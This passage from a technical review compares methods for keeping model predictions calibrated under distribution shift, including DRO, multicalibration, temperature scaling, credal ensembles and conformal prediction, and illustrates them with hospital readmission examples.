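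It is less clear that the ratio caused this improvement. For two of the four networks in the ImageNetV2 tests, the average ratio differed by no more than about 1% between the images people found hardest and those they found easiest. The method may therefore have helped partly by lowering confidence in general, which would improve any overconfident network. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that joint training changes the ratios, so that they no longer reliably estimate p_S(x)/p_T(x).

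### A few outcomes from the target

If some outcomes from the target population are known, the analyst can use them to correct the predictions directly. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores (log odds, for a yes-or-no outcome) by a single number that minimises log loss on the labelled cases. Wang and colleagues did this with labelled target images on VisDA and got a calibration error of 2.14%, practically the same as with their minimax method. But they report an accuracy of 55% before scaling and 77% after. Dividing every score by the same number cannot change which class has the highest score, so the two results cannot come from the same network, and the comparison is unreliable.

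Correcting only for the overall outcome rate would change nothing at hospital B, because the model from hospital A already predicts the correct average there, 30%. The analyst needs to spread the predictions out. Replacing each log odds z with 0.91 + 2.24z changes predictions of 20% to 10% and 40% to 50%, which are the rates at B.

If the two rates are estimated from 50 patients in each age group, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the younger group and 14 for the older group. The original predictions were off by 10 points, so a sample this small could easily fail to improve them.

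Recalibration cannot improve refinement. Unlike every other method here, it needs no assumption about how the target differs from the source, because it measures the difference. But the hospital first has to wait for its own outcomes, which takes at least a month if the model predicts readmission within 30 days.

### Ranges of probabilities from DRO

When no single probability can be trusted, a model can report a range. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train several networks with CVaR, using values of α spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, where α = 1 gives ERM. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions. For a new case, the range runs from the lowest to the highest probability the networks give. A wide range means the prediction depends heavily on how large a shift the analyst expects.

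In their tests, these ranges worked better than those of earlier ensembles for identifying images unlike the training data and medical cases in which a classifier should abstain. Both tasks require only that uncertain cases have wider ranges than others, not that the ranges contain the true probability.

There is reason to doubt that the range would usually contain the true risk in the target population. In the disease example, flexible networks with unlimited data would predict 20% for younger people and 40% for older people when α = 1, and 50% for everyone when α = 0.5. The ranges are therefore 20% to 50% for younger people and 40% to 50% for older people, but the risk for younger people at hospital B is 10%. This form of DRO moves predictions towards 50%, so the range allows for targets where outcomes are less predictable than in the source, but not for those where they are more predictable.

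### Prediction sets with a shift budget

Conformal prediction reports a set of outcomes instead of a probability. For the length of a hospital stay, the set could be an interval that should contain the actual length 90% of the time. The analyst scores each case in a held-out calibration sample by how far the prediction was from the outcome. The interval for a new patient contains every outcome whose score would not exceed a threshold. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new patient comes from the same population, that patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is within the threshold at least 90% of the time.

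This guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a stricter guarantee that must hold for nearly every individual sample. Conformal prediction achieves it by using a higher-ranked score as the threshold. For 95% confidence with 100 calibration cases, a binomial calculation gives the 96th smallest score. Wasserstein DRO instead adds a distance to the threshold.

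Long and colleagues find that the higher rank can overshoot when the largest scores are far apart, and that a well-chosen distance may avoid this. But unlike the rank, the distance that guarantees coverage depends on properties of the unknown distribution. The DRO threshold does, however, protect against every population in its ball.

To allow for a shift, both methods need a shift budget, which limits how far the target's distribution of scores can be from the source's. One budget that Long and colleagues consider, based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, lets a fraction ρ of the scores change arbitrarily and the rest change by at most ε. To keep 90% coverage, the analyst sets the threshold at the source's 90% + ρ quantile plus ε. If ρ is 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile plus ε. If ρ is above 10%, no finite threshold guarantees that coverage.

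Coverage declines steadily as the shift grows beyond the budget. For example, if 12% of the scores become very large, coverage can fall to 83% with a budget of ρ = 5% and to 78% with no budget.

The budget limits how much the scores can change, whatever the cause, so it can allow for conditional shift. However, prediction sets are not very informative for yes-or-no outcomes. In the readmission data, 88.8% of discharges from the other hospitals did not lead to a readmission, so predicting "no" for every child would almost achieve 90% coverage without identifying which children are at risk.

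Multicalibration can also produce intervals. Deng and colleagues replace the prediction error in the multicalibration condition with an indicator of whether the outcome is above the interval's lower limit, minus the desired frequency of that event. The limit then has approximately the right coverage under every covariate shift whose reweighting is in the collection, and the method needs no budget.

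### Comparing and combining the methods with DRO

| Method | Assumption about the target | Data from the target | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | it is in the uncertainty set | none | limit on expected loss | predictions can move away from the true risks |
| Multicalibration | covariate shift in the collection | none | approximate calibration | many cases from every group |
| Minimax with target inputs | covariate shift | inputs | limit on log loss | a new model for each target |
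| Recalibration | none | inputs and outcomes | calibration up to sampling error | collecting outcomes |
| Ensemble of DRO models | none stated | none | none | training several networks |
| Conformal prediction | the shift is within the budget | none | coverage | sets instead of probabilities |

DRO can supply the starting model for multicalibration, but the corrections undo some of its effects. If DRO predicts 50% for both age groups, multicalibration by age on the source data returns the predictions to the source rates of 20% and 40%. Ye and Li's result implies that the starting model matters only for patterns that no sum of functions from the collection can express. The corrections improve the predictions if only the mix of inputs changes, but they remove DRO's protection against conditional shift in the same groups.

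Recalibration in the target population combines better with DRO. Group DRO can train a model to ignore a misleading attribute, which improves refinement in a target population where the attribute no longer helps prediction. Recalibration can then correct the probabilities. Conformal prediction works with the scores of any model, including one trained by DRO.

None of these methods can give informative, calibrated probabilities for an unsampled population under an arbitrary conditional shift, because no single probability is right for every hospital the patients might come from. A range of probabilities would have to cover every possible risk, so without limits on the shift it would run from 0% to 100%.
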